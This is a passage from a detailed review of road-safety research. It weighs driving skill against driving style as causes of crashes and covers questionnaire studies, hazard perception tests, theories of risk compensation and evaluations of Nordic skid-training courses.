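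The survey measured attitudes, which the American study could not. On a five-point scale of approval of speeding, the motor sport participants averaged 3.31, the club members 2.76 and the panel 2.61. On a three-point scale of general risk-taking, the same groups averaged 1.19, 1.09 and 1.11. Relative to how much individual answers varied, the gap in attitudes to speeding was roughly twice as large as the gap in general risk-taking. Speeding was also what most clearly set racers apart in the American records. Because people answered after they had taken up the sport, the survey cannot show whether the attitudes or the sport came first.

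Road records also differed between kinds of racing. The odds of a road collision were about 3.6 times as high for participants who had raced stock cars as for those who had not, and 40% lower for those who had raced touring cars. Only about 70 people had raced stock cars, and Heesch and Ng tested many characteristics, so chance may have exaggerated these differences. If the differences are real, skill at controlling a car probably does not explain them, because both kinds of racing require it at speed. Heesch and Ng could not tell whether the two sports attract people with different personalities or give their drivers different experience.

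## Driving skill and driving style as separate predictors of crashes

Racing drivers handle a car better than most people and also like speed more, so their records cannot show which of the two affects their crashes. Researchers can learn more by measuring skill and style separately in ordinary drivers and testing how well each predicts crashes. *Behavioural correlates of individual differences in road traffic crash risk* (Elander, West and French, 1993) drew much the same distinction as Evans and defined skill by the limits of a person's performance. By this definition, a large difference in skill between two drivers may not show on an ordinary trip, because neither comes near those limits.

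### How researchers measure the two

Tests of control and reaction measure skill most directly. In *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (2010), Helman, Grayson and Parkes concluded that many measures of skill have no reliable link with crashes. Several aspects of style do seem to be linked to crashes, including speed, following distance and breaking traffic laws. Evans likewise saw no convincing link between performance and crashes in ordinary driving, except among older drivers, whose crash rates rise as their performance declines. One possible reason is that almost everyone who passes a licence test can already control a car well enough for normal traffic, so extra control rarely affects whether they crash.

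Tests are expensive to run on thousands of people, so most research relies on questionnaires. In one of these, the Driver Skill Inventory, drivers rate themselves from very weak to very strong on 20 items. Eleven cover perceptual-motor skills, such as reacting fast and controlling the vehicle. The other nine cover "safety skills", such as driving carefully, staying calm when irritated and keeping to speed limits. The safety skills mostly reflect driving style, since keeping to a speed limit takes willingness more than ability.

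The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which James Reason and colleagues developed in the late 1980s, is the most widely used of these instruments. Drivers report how often they have committed errors, lapses and violations, usually over the past year. Errors are actions that go wrong unintentionally, such as misjudgements, lapses are failures of memory, and violations are deliberate departures from rules or safe practice. Some versions separate aggressive violations from ordinary ones. Researchers usually treat errors and lapses as signs of poor skill and violations as signs of a risky style.

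For *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers*, Lajunen, Sullman and Gaygısız (2022) sent both questionnaires to 3,000 young Finnish drivers and got 1,058 replies. They reported correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Drivers who rated their perceptual-motor skills highly reported slightly fewer errors but more violations (r = .30 for ordinary violations and .34 for aggressive ones). Drivers who rated their safety skills highly reported far fewer violations (r = −.60 for ordinary and −.51 for aggressive). Drivers with more lifetime mileage rated their perceptual-motor skills higher and their safety skills lower.

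The correlation of −.60 arises partly because both questionnaires ask about obeying traffic rules. Perceptual-motor ratings correlate with violations partly because men rated their control higher and also reported more violations. The published correlations imply that this correlation falls from .30 to about .14 when sex and safety ratings are held constant. The ratings also do not show that skilled drivers break more rules, since people can overestimate their ability. The survey did not cover crashes, but Lajunen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the link between low safety ratings and outcomes such as crashes and tickets depended on how highly drivers rated their skill. This fits the idea that confidence in one's control is riskiest without a matching concern for safety.

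### How well the questionnaires predict crashes

De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, combined the studies that compared Driver Behaviour Questionnaire scores with crashes or measured speed. The table gives the average correlations.

| Outcome | Violations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that drivers reported themselves | .13 (67 samples) | .09 (56 samples) |
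| Crashes in official or company records | .04 (7 samples) | −.03 (4 samples) |
| Measured speed, on the road or in a simulator | .24 (20 samples) | −.08 (16 samples) |

A correlation of .13 is small but not negligible. Suppose 30% of drivers crash during a study. About 35% of the half who report more violations would crash, compared with about 25% of the other half. With the correlation of .04 found for recorded crashes, the figures would be about 31.5% and 28.5%.

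Such correlations have to be small because crashes are rare and depend heavily on chance. De Winter and colleagues simulated five million drivers who differed in their underlying tendency to crash, and worked out how well a perfect measure of that tendency would correlate with actual crashes. The highest possible correlation was

r = √(m / (m + k)),

where m is the average number of crashes per driver and k depends on how the tendency varies between drivers. They used an exponential distribution, in which most drivers have a low tendency and a few a high one, and this makes k equal to 1. If drivers average 0.5 crashes over three years, which is typical of self-reports, even a perfect measure would reach only .58. At 0.16 crashes, which is typical of official records, it would reach .37.

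Collecting more crashes per driver therefore makes the link easier to see. De Winter and colleagues reanalysed a British study that had surveyed new drivers four times over three years. Among the 975 drivers with complete answers, combining the surveys raised the correlation with self-reported crashes from .14 to .24 for violations and from .11 to .19 for errors. Violations and errors each predicted crashes after allowing for age, sex and mileage. In an analysis that included both and used ranks to limit the influence of extreme values, errors added almost nothing to the prediction from violations.

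The main objection to this research is that the same people report both their driving and their crashes. Someone who wants to look good may hide both speeding and crashes, while someone more candid may admit to both. The two answers would then be correlated even if speeding had no effect on crashes. Af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015), in *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, reanalysed the literature with many unpublished results added. They found much larger correlations in studies of self-reported crashes than in studies of recorded ones, and smaller correlations in studies that allowed for how much people drove. They concluded that the true correlation between violations and crashes is below .07.

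The rarity of recorded crashes explains some of this gap. If the highest possible correlation falls from .58 to .37, a correlation of .13 should fall to about .08 even if everybody answers honestly, which is roughly half of the drop to .04. Biased reporting could explain the rest, but so could chance, because the seven samples with recorded crashes contained fewer than 1,800 people. The samples were also an odd mix, including bus drivers, motorcyclists and a group of drivers with an average age of 80, and their correlations ranged from −.18 to .22.

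The results for speed are more convincing because instruments recorded the speeds. Most of the drivers come from one study that measured the speeds of 5,047 people without their noticing. People who admit to more violations on the questionnaire drive faster, and crash risk rises steeply with speed. The questionnaire therefore measures driving style, although it predicts an individual's crashes poorly.

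### The argument from age and sex

Evans argued for the importance of style without relying on questionnaires. Young drivers see better and react faster than older ones, yet they crash far more. In the American data Evans used in 1991, drivers aged 40 had about a sixth as many severe crashes per kilometre as drivers aged 20, and men had more than women at every age. Evans thought it implausible that growing skill could explain more than a small part of such a large fall.

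Evans then compared crashes with crime, noting that severe single-vehicle crashes per head of population vary with age and sex in much the same way as arrests for crimes unrelated to driving. Nobody thinks that 40-year-olds are arrested less than 20-year-olds because they have learned how to obey the law, and Evans argued that we should be equally wary of thinking that they crash less because they have learned how to avoid crashes. In the 2004 version, Evans added that testosterone levels follow a similar pattern.

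Young drivers' quick reactions and good eyesight matter to this argument only if those abilities prevent crashes. Sharp eyesight does not seem to, as discussed in the first section. A 20-year-old may brake sooner once a child steps into the road but be slower to notice that the child is about to step out. Evans accepted that better information processing might contribute to the fall in crashes, but only a little.

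The effect of age is also hard to separate from that of experience, because a typical 20-year-old has driven for a few years and a typical 40-year-old for more than twenty. British researchers separated the two by comparing people who had started driving at different ages. According to Helman and colleagues, both age and experience lower crash risk, but experience matters more. Driving differs from burglary in this respect, because people do not need years of practice to avoid committing burglary.

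The similar curves for crashes and arrests are weak evidence on their own. Both show rates per head of population, so the crash curve partly reflects how much people drive, and Evans acknowledged that men drive more than women. Many other things also peak in youth and then decline.

Data on individuals support Evans better. In a Dutch study that Evans cites, 31% of the men involved in a random sample of crashes had criminal records, compared with 15% of men in general. Some of this difference may arise because young men are common both among people who crash and among people with criminal records. But among the drivers in these crashes, those who had been driving riskily just before the crash had a police record for violent crime 2.6 times as often as the rest. A difference in how much the two groups drove is unlikely to explain this, since everyone in the comparison had crashed.

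Direct observation also suggests that driving style matters. Evans and Wasielewski photographed cars from bridges over American freeways and looked up the owners' ages and sex. Younger drivers followed the car in front more closely than older ones, and men more closely than women. Wasielewski found the same pattern for speed on a rural road. In a 1977 British analysis cited by de Winter and colleagues, 25% of men at fault in a crash had been driving too fast for the conditions, compared with 12% of women, but errors of skill were nearly twice as common among the women.

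The comparison between men and women is therefore the stronger half of Evans's argument, since men and women of the same age have usually been driving for a similar number of years. But the difference between the sexes may be smaller for ordinary crashes than for severe ones. In a survey of 911 American high-school students, boys and girls had broadly similar numbers of crashes per mile in their first months of driving.

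### What changes in the first months

The main evidence against Evans's conclusion is how quickly new drivers become safer. Mayhew and colleagues examined the records of 40,661 drivers in Nova Scotia, Canada. Helman and colleagues report that the crash rate in this study fell by 33% between the first and sixth months after licensing. Maturity probably doesn't explain much of this fall, because people hardly mature in five months and the rate fell by 27% even among those who started at 20 or older. The high-school survey, by McCartt and colleagues, shows an even steeper fall when experience is measured in miles.

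| Miles driven since getting a licence | Crashes per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|
| First 250 | 3.2 |
| By 500 | 1.8 |
| By 750 | 1.3 |
| By 1,000 | about 0.7 |

The crash rate dropped by more than three-quarters within 1,000 miles. The students reported their own crashes and mileage, and those who drove very little appear only in the early figures, so low-mileage bias may exaggerate the drop. The figures also include minor crashes, while Evans studied severe ones. But if learning accounts for even half of the drop, it is harder to dismiss learning as a minor influence on crash rates.

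A safer style probably doesn't explain why new drivers crash less as they gain experience. In the British study that surveyed new drivers four times, they reported more violations, such as speeding and running red lights, over three years, while their crash risk fell. The risk also fell quickly at first and more slowly later, as is typical of learning. Drivers may be learning to react to hazards as they develop. Kinnear and colleagues measured sweating in the skin as drivers watched films of developing hazards. Novices who had driven more than 1,000 miles reacted much as experienced drivers did, while those with fewer miles reacted less often.

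These results also cast doubt on the comparison between errors and violations. Scores for errors stay roughly constant during the years when drivers are improving fastest. De Winter and colleagues suggest that people forget their errors or judge themselves against equally inexperienced friends. If the error scale cannot detect this improvement, its weak correlation with crashes is poor evidence of how much skill matters.

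Skill cannot be the whole explanation for new drivers' crashes, though. In Nova Scotia, learners crashed very rarely while supervised, and their crash rate did not change over two years of practice. It jumped when they started driving alone. Passing the test had not made them less skilled, but they no longer had an experienced companion and could now drive at night, when tired or with friends in the car.

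### Hazard perception tests

Hazard perception is the skill of noticing early that a traffic situation may become dangerous. In the usual test, people watch films shot from a driver's position and press a button or click when they see a hazard developing. In one British example, a cyclist comes round a bend towards the viewer, just beyond a parked car. Another car then appears behind the cyclist. It will have to pull out to overtake, and will meet the viewer's car as the viewer passes the parked car. An experienced driver may respond on first seeing the cyclist. Someone who waits until the other car pulls out scores badly, however quickly they react.

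Several licensing authorities have used such tests on large numbers of new drivers, so researchers can compare scores with later crashes. In the British study, drivers with the highest scores had 15.6% fewer crashes in their first year than those who had only just passed. This figure excludes crashes during low-speed manoeuvres and those for which the driver accepted no blame, and the true reduction could be as small as 4.5%. Crashes of the same kind also fell by an estimated 17.4% when the test was introduced, perhaps because learners practised for it. Both results rely on drivers' own reports.

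Two Australian studies found a similar relationship. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, studied new drivers in Queensland. Those who failed the hazard perception test were 25% more likely (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%) to crash while moving in the following year, excluding crashes while parking or reversing. The comparison adjusted for age, sex and how much they drove.

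The other study, by Boufous and colleagues, used police records for 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. As Raftery and Wundersitz (2026) report in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, drivers who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time. The ratio was 2.5 among men, but women showed no increase in risk. The test also could not identify risky drivers who had failed only once. Repeated failure might reflect carelessness or trouble with tests in general as well as poor hazard perception.

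A broader test of driving also predicts crashes. Walshe and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash*, tracked police-reported crashes among 16,914 Ohio drivers under 25 who had taken a virtual driving test when they applied for a licence. Drivers whose test showed no problems had a crash risk 10% below average. The worst group's risk was 11% above average, or about 23% above the best group's. But the researchers labelled the worst group as having "dangerous behavior" as well as major problems, so their test measured style along with skill. They did not adjust for how much people drove. One of the researchers has an ownership interest in the company behind the test, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Virtual driving assessment predicts risk of crashing for newly licensed teen drivers* (2023).

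The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) reports the most recent large study, which compared the test results of 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State with phone recordings of their speeding, hard braking and distraction. For every 10% improvement on questions about hazards that lead to rear-end collisions, a learner was 20% less likely to count as a high-risk driver. The official road test had limited predictive value overall. Learners who could not parallel park or park securely on a hill were 33% more likely to count as high-risk, but with so many test items, one or two may predict risk by chance. The study did not use crashes to measure risk, so it shows only that better hazard perception is associated with safer driving as recorded by phone.

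### Skill, style or neither

Hazard perception can reasonably be called a skill, because it improves with experience and practice, and a driver who does not notice a danger cannot choose to avoid it. In one study that de Winter and colleagues cite, hazard test scores correlated at about .35 with drivers' self-reported errors but only about .10 with their violations. If hazard perception were mainly a matter of style, the scores should have correlated more strongly with violations than with errors.

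The usual tests may still partly measure driving style, because pressing the button involves judging whether a situation is dangerous as well as noticing it. Two people may see the cyclist at the same moment, but one of them, who is used to squeezing through small gaps, does not think the situation dangerous enough to report. That person gets a low score because they tolerate risk. Psychologists similarly distinguish the ability to detect a signal from the willingness to report it.

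Researchers can reduce this problem by stopping the film just as a hazard begins to develop and asking what will happen next. The answers then don't depend on how much danger people are willing to accept. Such tests generally still distinguish experienced drivers from novices, so at least part of what drivers learn is a real ability. However, the British and New South Wales tests measured reaction time, so they may predict crashes partly because their scores reflect driving style. There is slight evidence for this in a study that Raftery and Wundersitz cite, where drivers with traffic violations were worse than others at locating hazards but no worse at predicting what would happen.

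Hazard perception is therefore best treated as a skill that current licensing tests measure imperfectly. Because Evans's own definition of skill includes perceiving, the evidence supports the claim that skill has little to do with crashes only for car handling. Nobody has reliably shown that quicker reactions or finer control reduce crashes among licensed drivers in ordinary self-paced driving, at least before old age. Racing and skid courses mostly develop control, while new drivers seem to gain most of their safety from learning to spot and anticipate hazards.

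## How drivers use added skill: speed, margins and compensation

Better car control may fail to reduce crashes because drivers use it for other purposes, such as going faster. Compensation is a change in behaviour that uses up part or all of a safety gain. The idea goes back at least to 1938, when the psychologists Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn how quickly they could stop and would leave the same relative margin as before. Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), also quotes a 1949 reply by Smeed, who expected some tendency to compensate in nearly every case but saw no reason why it should cancel the gain exactly.

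According to this argument, drivers control how difficult their task is, mainly by choosing a speed that keeps the drive at a level of comfort, difficulty or risk that suits them. Extra skill makes any given speed feel easier. Drivers who want the drive to feel as it did before will therefore go faster, leave smaller gaps or set out in worse weather, and lose part of the safety gain.

Few dispute that drivers choose their own speed on an open road, though in heavy traffic the car in front largely determines it. It is less certain that added skill makes driving easier. In *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour*, Lewis-Evans (2012) recommends Hedlund's four conditions for compensation: people must know that something has changed, it must affect them, they must have a reason to act differently, and they must be free to do so. Drivers who have learned to brake better can feel the difference at every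 junction, but they may not need skid correction for years, although knowing they have that skill could make them bolder on ice.

### A worked example

Stopping distances show how a driver can exchange skill for speed. If a driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a steady a metres per second squared, a car travelling at v metres per second stops in

d = vt + v²/2a.

The first term is the distance the car covers before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. If a is 7 m/s², as in hard braking on a dry road, a driver going 72 km/h (20 m/s) who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 30 m before braking and about 29 m while braking, so the car stops in about 59 m.

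If practice cuts the driver's reaction time to 1.0 second, the car stops from 72 km/h in about 49 m, 10 m less than before. The driver could instead travel at about 81 km/h and still stop in the original 59 m, but the car would have 26% more kinetic energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. A driver who speeds up only to 76 km/h keeps slightly more than half of the 10 m gained.

If an obstacle appears 50 m ahead, the driver who now does 81 km/h hits it at about 39 km/h, the same as at the old speed with the old reaction time. If the obstacle appears only 20 m ahead, the driver has no time to brake and hits it at 81 km/h instead of 72.

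The faster driver also depends on reacting quickly every time. A driver who is looking at a phone and takes 2 seconds to react needs about 81 m to stop from 81 km/h, compared with 69 m from 72 km/h. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the quick driver needs 95 m to stop from 81 km/h, and the slower-reacting driver needs 87 m from 72 km/h. So a skilled driver who goes faster but keeps the same margin as the slower driver in good conditions has a smaller margin than that driver when distracted or on a wet road.

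### What drivers try to keep steady

Theories of driving disagree about what drivers try to regulate. Summala and Näätänen argue in *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions* that drivers pursue their motives, such as reaching their destination, in a way that lets them feel no risk of an accident. On this view, drivers feel no risk on most trips, and when a margin becomes too short, the feeling of risk makes them back off. But with experience, driving becomes a habit and drivers become harder to frighten, so they keep margins that are too short and make dangerous manoeuvres without wanting any risk.

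Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory holds that people have a target level of risk they accept, which depends on the benefits and disadvantages they see in safe and unsafe behaviour (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011). If driving becomes safer, they take more risks until their accident risk per hour returns to the target. Under this theory, a course in car control could reduce crashes per hour only if it also made people less willing to accept risk. But at the same risk per hour, a driver who speeds up from 72 to 81 km/h has about 11% fewer crashes per kilometre, because they cover more distance each hour.

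Ray Fuller's task-capability model compares what a driver can do with what the situation demands. Capability depends on physical traits such as reaction time and on training and experience, and temporary states such as tiredness or drunkenness reduce it. Demands come from the road, the weather, other traffic, the car and its speed. The task becomes more difficult as the demands approach the driver's capability, and the driver loses control if they exceed it. Even then, others may prevent a collision by getting out of the way.

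The model alone does not predict how drivers will behave. Fuller added a prediction in *Towards a general theory of driver behaviour*, which argues that drivers keep the difficulty of driving within a range they prefer, mainly by adjusting their speed. A later version of the theory gave the feeling of risk a similar role. The table shows what the three theories imply.

| | Risk homeostasis | Fuller's theory | Zero-risk theory |
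|---|---|---|---|
| A driver gains better control | Takes more risks until crash risk per hour is back at the target | Speeds up until the task feels as difficult as before | Speeds up only if a feeling of risk was holding the speed down |
| A driver gets tired | Takes fewer risks, to stay at the target | Slows down or leaves longer gaps | Changes nothing until a margin feels too short |
| Lasting effect of better control on crashes | None per hour | Depends on how well drivers judge their new ability | A reduction, which habit may wear away |

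Risk homeostasis makes the strongest prediction and has the most evidence against it. Evans pointed out that deaths per distance travelled were more than nine times as high on some American rural roads as on urban Interstates, and more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Converting these figures to deaths per hour would not remove the differences. Wilde pointed to deaths per head of population, which showed no clear trend in the United States between 1927 and 1987. But that rate fell by about a quarter between 1966 and 1987, and a stable rate per head could also mean that people drove much more as each kilometre became safer.

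Evans compares debating risk homeostasis theory to debating whether the earth is flat. That is too dismissive, since the theory can be right that people compensate even if it is wrong that they compensate exactly. Lewis-Evans notes that a 2001 review by Huguenin and Rumar found that the theory had considerable support but was largely impossible to disprove.

Fuller's theory has had mixed results. In one experiment, Fuller, McHugh and Pender showed people films of roads at speeds that rose in steps of 5 mph. Ratings of difficulty and of the feeling of risk both rose steadily with speed and correlated at .81, but estimates of the chance of a crash rose only above a certain speed. This is a problem for Wilde's theory, because people can hardly use crash risk to choose between speeds that seem equally risky to them. However, the participants were watching films rather than driving, and they may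 not have distinguished clearly between "difficult" and "risky".

Fuller also had 12 army drivers follow another truck for 11 hours a day on four consecutive days. As they grew tired, they left longer gaps, as the theory predicts. Broughton and colleagues reasoned that riding in towns is especially difficult for motorcyclists, so they should speed less there than car drivers. Motorcyclists said that they did, but studies that measured speeds in Britain, Italy and Cambodia found them going faster than cars in towns. A defender of the theory could reply that motorcyclists prefer a more difficult task. The theory does not specify how wide the preferred range is or how people set it, so one can make it fit almost any result.

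After four simulator experiments, Lewis-Evans preferred theories in which drivers feel risk only when a safety margin becomes too short. If these theories are right, a driver whose speed depends on habit, traffic or the speed limit could become more skilled through training without driving faster.

### Trading time against safety

Economic models offer a reason to expect partial compensation. They assume that drivers weigh the time they save by going faster against the greater danger. In a simple version, the cost of driving one kilometre is

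A/v + sBv⁴.

The first term is the cost of time and the second is the cost of crashes. A and B are constants, and s falls as the driver becomes more skilled. The fourth power only illustrates how steeply danger may rise with speed. The total cost is lowest when v⁵ = A/(4sB).

Suppose training halves s, making the driver twice as safe at any given speed. The best speed rises by 15%, and the cost of crashes falls by 13% instead of 50%. The driver has used about three-quarters of the safety gain to save time. If something else fixes the speed, the cost of crashes falls by the full 50%.

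Evans doubts that people drive this way, since most are not trying to save every second. In one August survey in Kuwait, 30% of the people in cars were driving around just to keep cool in the air conditioning. Still, the calculation shows that drivers who care about safety could use up most of a gain without aiming for any particular level of risk.

### Drivers who cannot set the pace

Skill should therefore reduce crashes most when drivers cannot use it to go faster. The bus and tram studies in the first section partly support this. Drivers in Helsinki and Calgary who did better on tests crashed less, though the British study found no significant effect. Evans likens driving on a timetable to flying an airliner, where skill should also make the work safer.

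The correlation in Helsinki might also have been stronger than in other groups even if compensation did not exist, because tests can predict crashes better when each driver has more of them. By the formula in the previous section, a perfect measure of crash tendency could reach a correlation of .87 if drivers averaged three crashes, far above the limit for ordinary motorists' official records. Bus drivers spend their working days in city traffic, and the Helsinki research covered 26 years, so there were probably far more crashes per driver than in a typical study of motorists. The Helsinki drivers' crash rates were also stable over long periods, so there were lasting differences for the tests to predict.

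Bus drivers also have some freedom to brake late or pull out into a small gap. The bus studies are consistent with compensation but support it only modestly. A better comparison would be to give bus drivers and ordinary motorists the same tests and follow both groups until they had similar numbers of crashes.

### How much of the gain drivers use up

Evans measures compensation by comparing the actual improvement in safety with the improvement engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour:

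actual gain = (1 + f) × expected gain.

If drivers do not react at all, f is 0. If their reaction cancels the whole gain, f is −1. Values between 0 and −1 mean partial compensation, and values below −1 mean that the measure makes things worse. Drivers can also become more careful, which makes f positive.

Evans estimates that f for seat-belt laws is between −0.1 and 0.2, so drivers who have to wear belts do not seem to drive much more dangerously. This is weak evidence about skill, because a belt does not make a car easier to control. A closer comparison is studded tyres, whose effect drivers can feel as they drive. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than those without, but still had a larger margin before skidding.

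Evans and Herman measured the trade more exactly. They asked drivers waiting at a crossing to judge the last moment they would pull out in front of an approaching car, and set the waiting car to accelerate either strongly or weakly. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, but they used up 74% of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so f was about −0.74. The test took place on private roads with an experimenter watching, so drivers in real traffic might use up more or less.

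Anti-lock brakes provide the best-known evidence for full compensation. They stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner. According to one analysis, they would reduce severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15% if every car had them. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment that tested the competing prediction, based on risk homeostasis, that they would make no difference. Researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes and collected crash data from 1981 to 1983.

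Some types of crash became less common and others more common, with no net change. The drivers seem to have reduced their care on snow and ice by more than the better brakes justified. The researchers identified six kinds of compensation, including paying less attention because the car felt safer. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than German insurance data. In those data, cars with anti-lock brakes tended to crash more, possibly because riskier drivers had chosen to buy them.

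However, the experiment does not show that the drivers offset the brakes' whole safety benefit. Reliably detecting even a 15% reduction in crashes takes about 650 crashes in the group without the brakes, by the method in the first section, and a single taxi fleet may well have had too few. Evans notes that the additional crashes were less severe than those the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm.

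Some disappointing results for anti-lock brakes may have causes other than driver compensation. *The antilock braking system anomaly* discusses American data on 1992 General Motors cars. Those with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes that killed people outside the car, but their own occupants were more likely to die. If drivers had become more reckless, they should have endangered other people too. The increase in occupant deaths also weakened in later years. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that many drivers did not get the benefit even when they understood the system, perhaps because they were physically less able to use the brakes than younger men.

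Electronic stability control is the clearest evidence against full compensation. Fisa and colleagues linked it to a 49% reduction in single-vehicle crashes, which already includes any compensation by drivers. If stability control caused the whole reduction, 1 + f in the equation is at least 0.49, because no device can prevent more than 100% of crashes. Drivers would then have used up at most about half of its potential benefit for these crashes.

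Drivers may compensate less for stability control because it does nothing noticeable until the car begins to slide, which rarely happens to most people. De Winter and Kovácsová note that it is unknown whether learners should practise situations in which the system activates, because the experience might make them overconfident. A skid course might similarly make drivers more aware of their new ability than an automatic system would.

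The evidence supports partial compensation for improvements that drivers can feel, and it contradicts the idea that drivers always use up the whole gain. It is uncertain how much they use up when their own skill improves, because none of these studies trained people and then recorded how fast they drove. Better braking skill or quicker reactions probably resemble better tyres and stronger acceleration, so drivers may well use up much of the gain when the road is clear and little when traffic or a timetable determines their speed.

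Partial compensation can explain why a course has only a small benefit, but it cannot explain an increase in crashes. For crashes to increase, drivers would have to add more risk by driving less cautiously than their new skill removed, perhaps because a course raised their confidence more than their ability. Something similar seems to have happened to pedestrians in a study Evans describes of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings. Relative to the number of people crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted crossings. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

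## Nordic skid courses and crashes on slippery roads

Most claims that skid training has increased crashes go back to Norway and Finland, which required new drivers to practise on a slippery track. Sweden had a similar compulsory course.

The case for such courses looked strong. According to *Safety Aspects While Operating in Winter* (1989), the effects of darkness and slippery surfaces on crashes per kilometre multiply. If each doubled the risk, an icy road at night would be four times as dangerous as a dry road by day. A Nordic learner who passes the driving test in May may not drive on ice until November, and then alone. On a closed track, the learner can feel the car slide with an instructor close by and nothing to hit.

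The early courses concentrated on skid recovery, or regaining control of a car that has already lost grip. This is hard to learn quickly. *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety research institute SWOV, describes the necessary actions as complex and sometimes counterintuitive. For example, when the rear of the car slides right, the driver has to steer right and resist the urge to brake.

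Speed matters more than technique, because no technique can create grip. Suppose a car can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road and at 1 m/s² on ice. From 50 km/h, its braking distance is about 14 m on the dry road and 96 m on the ice. From 40 km/h on ice, it is 62 m, and a driver travelling at 50 km/h would need 56% more grip to stop in that distance. A driver who gains confidence and drives at 55 km/h instead of 50 needs 21% more distance to brake, so a small rise in speed can cancel a useful gain in control.

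### Norway's two phases

Norway introduced its courses in ice driving and night driving in 1979, along with two-phase training, according to *Differensiert føreropplæring* (Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg, 2008). After basic training in phase 1, new drivers held a preliminary licence and had to return for phase 2, which again included a course on slippery roads and a course in the dark.

Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the driver education*, estimated the effect of each part on crash risk by comparing drivers who had taken it with drivers who had not. Neither the phase 1 courses nor the period with a preliminary licence had any effect. In phase 2, the ice course raised crash risk and the night course lowered it. Both effects lasted a couple of years and appeared only among men.

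Some later accounts misreport this result. In the literature review *The accident liability of young/novice drivers and the effectiveness of driver licensing*, Twisk (1995) first writes that the phase 2 group had more crashes both in the dark and on slippery roads. But the passage Twisk then quotes from Glad reports significantly fewer crashes in the dark for the night course, and Glad's own summary agrees with the quotation.

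The opposite results make some kinds of selection less likely. If the men who took phase 2 had driven more, or more carelessly, than the others, they should have had more crashes at night as well as on ice. But a difference that affected only icy roads could still have produced the pattern. For instance, men who took the ice course may have lived where winters are longer.

The difference between men and women is less certain than it sounds, because a significant effect in only one group does not prove that the two groups differ, especially if one has few crashes. If women had a quarter as many crashes as men, the margin of error for women would be twice as wide, and an effect of the same size could easily have failed to reach significance.

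Glad attributed the contrast between the courses to their different aims and the way instructors ran them. The ice course aimed to improve drivers' car handling. As Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg explain the argument, this may have given men an exaggerated belief in their skill and less respect for ice. Because a night course cannot improve eyesight, its main lesson is probably how little drivers can see, which gives them a reason to slow down.

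Norway later abolished phase 2. In *Calculation of the costs of driver training*, Christensen (1997) attributed a slight fall in the social cost of driver training mainly to this change. In *Accident risk among novice drivers*, Sagberg (1997) surveyed about 23,000 drivers aged 18 to 20 who had got their licences before or after Norway changed its rules in 1994–95, and found no difference in crash risk. Even if the end of phase 2 was among those changes, this finding is weak evidence about the ice course. Ending phase 2 removed both a course that seemed to help and one that seemed to harm, and the reform also cut compulsory lessons, allowed more private practice and made the driving test more extensive.

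### What happened in Finland

Finland added a compulsory skid course when it reformed its driver training in 1990. To measure the effect, researchers posted questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers picked at random from the licence register, and 74.7% replied. Half had got their licences in 1989, before the course existed, and half in 1990, after it began. They reported how much they had driven and any crashes they had been in during the 6 to 18 months since licensing. The reform had no effect on slippery-road crashes among either men or women.

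Learners could avoid the course only by choosing when to get their licence, so the weather is a bigger problem here than selection. The two groups drove through partly different winters, and a milder winter for the trained group could hide a harmful effect of the course or be mistaken for a benefit.

The survey was also less sensitive than its size suggests. About 30,600 people replied, or roughly 15,300 in each group. By the method in the first section, the survey would have needed about 1,150 slippery-road crashes among the untrained drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% rise. More than 7% of those drivers would have had to crash on a slippery road during the study period. The survey might therefore have missed a small increase, though it would almost certainly have detected a large one.

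A second questionnaire went to 1,300 drivers from the old and new systems, once just after they got their licences and again six months to a year later. Those who had taken the skid course were more confident in their skills on slippery roads and less afraid of driving on them. The researchers argued that high confidence does not necessarily make drivers less safe, because safety depends on how and for what purpose they use their skills.

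Some summaries nevertheless say that the Finnish course increased crashes. For example, a position paper from the International Road Federation (2014), a membership body for the road sector, reports an adverse effect in Finland similar to Norway's. The claim probably goes back to a 1992 report by Keskinen and colleagues. According to Twisk's summary, attitudes and crash rates improved among drivers aged 21 to 50 but worsened among those aged 18 to 20, even though the course's designers had tried to avoid making learners overconfident.

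The two Finnish results are compatible because the 1992 report split drivers by age, while the analysis that found no effect split them by sex. Opposite effects in younger and older drivers could therefore have partly cancelled out in the second analysis. For example, if drivers aged 18 to 20 had four-fifths of the slippery-road crashes, a 5% rise among them would cancel a 20% fall among the rest. Both studies examined the same reform and may have included some of the same drivers, so they should not count as two independent tests. The Finnish course made no measurable difference to slippery-road crashes among new drivers overall. It may have harmed the youngest, but anyone who cites that finding should also cite the benefit among older learners.

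### Heavy vehicles and the pooled results

Norway also had a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. In one of three evaluations of the course, Christensen and Glad (1996) found that drivers who had taken it had a significantly higher crash risk than drivers who had not.

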